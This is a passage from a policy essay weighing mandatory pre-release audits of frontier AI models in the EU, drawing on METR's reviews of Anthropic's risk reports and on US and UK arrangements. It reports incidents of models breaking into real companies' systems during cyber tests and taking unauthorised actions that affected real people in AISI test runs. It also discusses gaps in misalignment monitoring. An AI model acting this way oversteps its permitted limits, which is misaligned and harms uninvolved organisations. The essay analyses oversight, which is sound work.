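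Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible while leaving providers free to make them. She notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. An audit would fall between the two. It would solve less of the problem if the provider could choose and pay the auditor, because an auditor hoping for another contract may also stop after five attempts. The Commission could assign auditors and charge providers a fee, but it would need enough staff to run the scheme.

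Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps even before the outsiders start work. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The search missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Although it had already searched for incidents and made its findings public, it discovered the fourth only because it was preparing to show its records to METR.

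Supporters of audits can also argue that enforcement comes too late for some harms, since a criminal needs only a few days with a capable model to attack a hospital. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Commission has warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing. The Commission's power to order urgent measures is of limited use if the full test results arrive three weeks after launch, as the Code allows.

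A simpler way to fix the timing would be to require the full Model Report a month before release. The AI Office could then ask questions or use its powers while the provider could still change its plans. That would give the EU much of the benefit of an audit without a new profession of auditors, although officials would still be relying on the provider's own account.

Another argument for mandatory audits is that regulators don't let manufacturers of medicines or aircraft decide alone that their products are safe. But drug regulators agree on how to measure whether a medicine works, whereas SaferAI's experts could not agree even roughly on how much damage an AI model would add.

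### The arguments against

The most serious objection is probably that the tests are immature. To block dangerous models and let the others through, an auditor has to be able to say what a model can't do. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well on them to establish a limit. METR had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

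However, an audit could check whether the provider made enough attempts, whether the safeguards work as described and whether the report leaves out bad results, without giving a pass or fail. An auditor can check those things even when the tests are too easy for the model. A law that blocked a release because a model had crossed a threshold would be harder to justify, since experts might revise the threshold six months later.

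The shortage of evaluators depends on how many models the duty would cover. Suppose that 15 providers each release four models a year and that a cyber audit takes one team 20 business days. The 60 audits would occupy about five teams all year. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 operations, 300 models could need an audit, which would occupy about 25 teams. The other systemic risks would need their own specialists. Five teams seem achievable within a few years, particularly if a legal duty gave testing firms a reliable market, but 25 would be much harder.

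Developers object to the cost of evaluations and the risk to their intellectual property, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). The article also mentions a July open letter in which more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned that restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI in too few hands. The letter was about open weights rather than audits, but an expensive audit could have a similar effect. OpenAI could easily pay a million euros for one, but a university or small firm might give up on publishing its model.

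Audits also take time, during which defenders can't use the model either. The extra delay might be small for signatories of the Code, because they already have to use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. Companies that have refused to sign would notice the difference most. If the law allowed it, a provider could also give vetted security teams early access during the audit.

Each additional auditor increases the risk that secrets will leak. A cyber auditor may hold a version of the model without safeguards and a list of unrepaired flaws. Tests can also do harm by accident. In all four incidents that Anthropic examined, the same outside partner had built the evaluation, and a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Experienced government testers have had trouble too. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43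 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, and has since stopped doing so.

These accidents are a good reason to license auditors and inspect their test systems, but a weaker reason to leave testing to the providers, who run the same dangerous tests. Auditors could work on the provider's premises to reduce the risk of theft, but the provider might then see the AI Office's private tasks.

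Finally, providers might release their models later in Europe, or not at all. The Mythos affair makes this a realistic worry, and an audit requirement would give companies another reason to launch elsewhere first. The requirement would also do little about open-weight models from abroad, since anyone in the EU could download one that had never been audited. But the EU is a large market, and the law would be meant to delay a model if an audit found that it helped criminals far more than defenders.

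Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by requiring an audit only when a model is clearly better at hacking than anything already on the market, much as the Code exempts models that are "similarly safe". That would need only a few audit teams and would spare most small developers. Someone would still have to define "clearly better", and the consortium's tests and thresholds would be most useful for that.

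### Voluntary audits in the United States and Britain

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments over a legal duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord leaves room for a federal law later. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

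According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord calls on developers to use outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls and ask it to check only a few of them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter professional standards would suit her business, but her criticism is fair. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to state in their reports what they did not examine. Both requirements would be just as useful in the EU.

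The Accord covers Meta, which hasn't signed the EU's Code. But it concerns whether a company's safety controls work, not whether a particular model is fit for release. Even so, it weakens the complaint that audits would be too burdensome, since some of the largest American providers have now agreed to them. If the auditors produce good reports, the AI Office could ask to see them.

The US government has a separate arrangement for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June, but has kept the terms confidential. In September, American advocacy groups asked the president to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the terms, outsiders can't tell what the government examines or what happens if it finds a danger.

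In Britain, AISI tests models by agreement with their providers. This has worked well for the companies that take part. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI versions of the two Astra models without cyber safeguards. If the results could have blocked the models' release, OpenAI might have cooperated less, and it would have had a reason to dispute every detail of the practice network.

The drawback is that a provider can refuse, or offer a version that suits it, and the companies that most need testing may be the least willing to accept it. The AI Office can compel access but has no comparable record of testing. It could perhaps rely on cooperation for most models and use Article 92, when its conditions are met, for providers that refuse.

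### What METR's reviews of Anthropic established

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on access. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, or models acting on aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

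Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had said, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

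A simple approval procedure would have recorded "low risk" and missed the more important finding. If the models are safe mainly because they lack ability, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Reviewers can find a weakness like this by reading a company's argument closely, but they can't discover a failed test that the company never wrote down. Jurkovic and colleagues had no other evidence to check the report against.

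METR had much better access for a second project, about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An audit ought to bring out this kind of disagreement, because the provider both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

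The public can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted material. A legal duty to send the full version to the AI Office could improve on this. It wouldn't remove all doubt, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

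An audit of hacking ability should be able to establish more. If a model takes over a practice network, the auditor can see that without guessing at the model's aims. But a review of the safeguards has the same weakness as METR's work on misalignment, since the auditor can report only that no known jailbreak succeeded.

### Models that companies use only internally

An audit required only before release would not cover models that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one such model, Model 2, which in mid-July was the company's most capable and slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic has its own review before internal use, but a duty to audit models before placing them on the EU market would not have applied to Model 2, because only Anthropic could use it.

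For cyber offence, release is often the right time to test a model, because that is when criminals might first get access to it. But someone could steal a model before release, or an AI agent used inside the company that developed it could attack other people's systems on its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from internal agents in a pilot study of those used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than assessing a single model at release.

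The EU could follow that example by requiring an audit every six months, which would cover whatever models the company was using at the time. The legal basis would be less certain than for an audit at release, because the Act is unclear about research and internal use. But if the rule applied only to releases, a provider could keep its strongest model off the European market to avoid an audit of that model, while still using it to develop the weaker ones it sold there.
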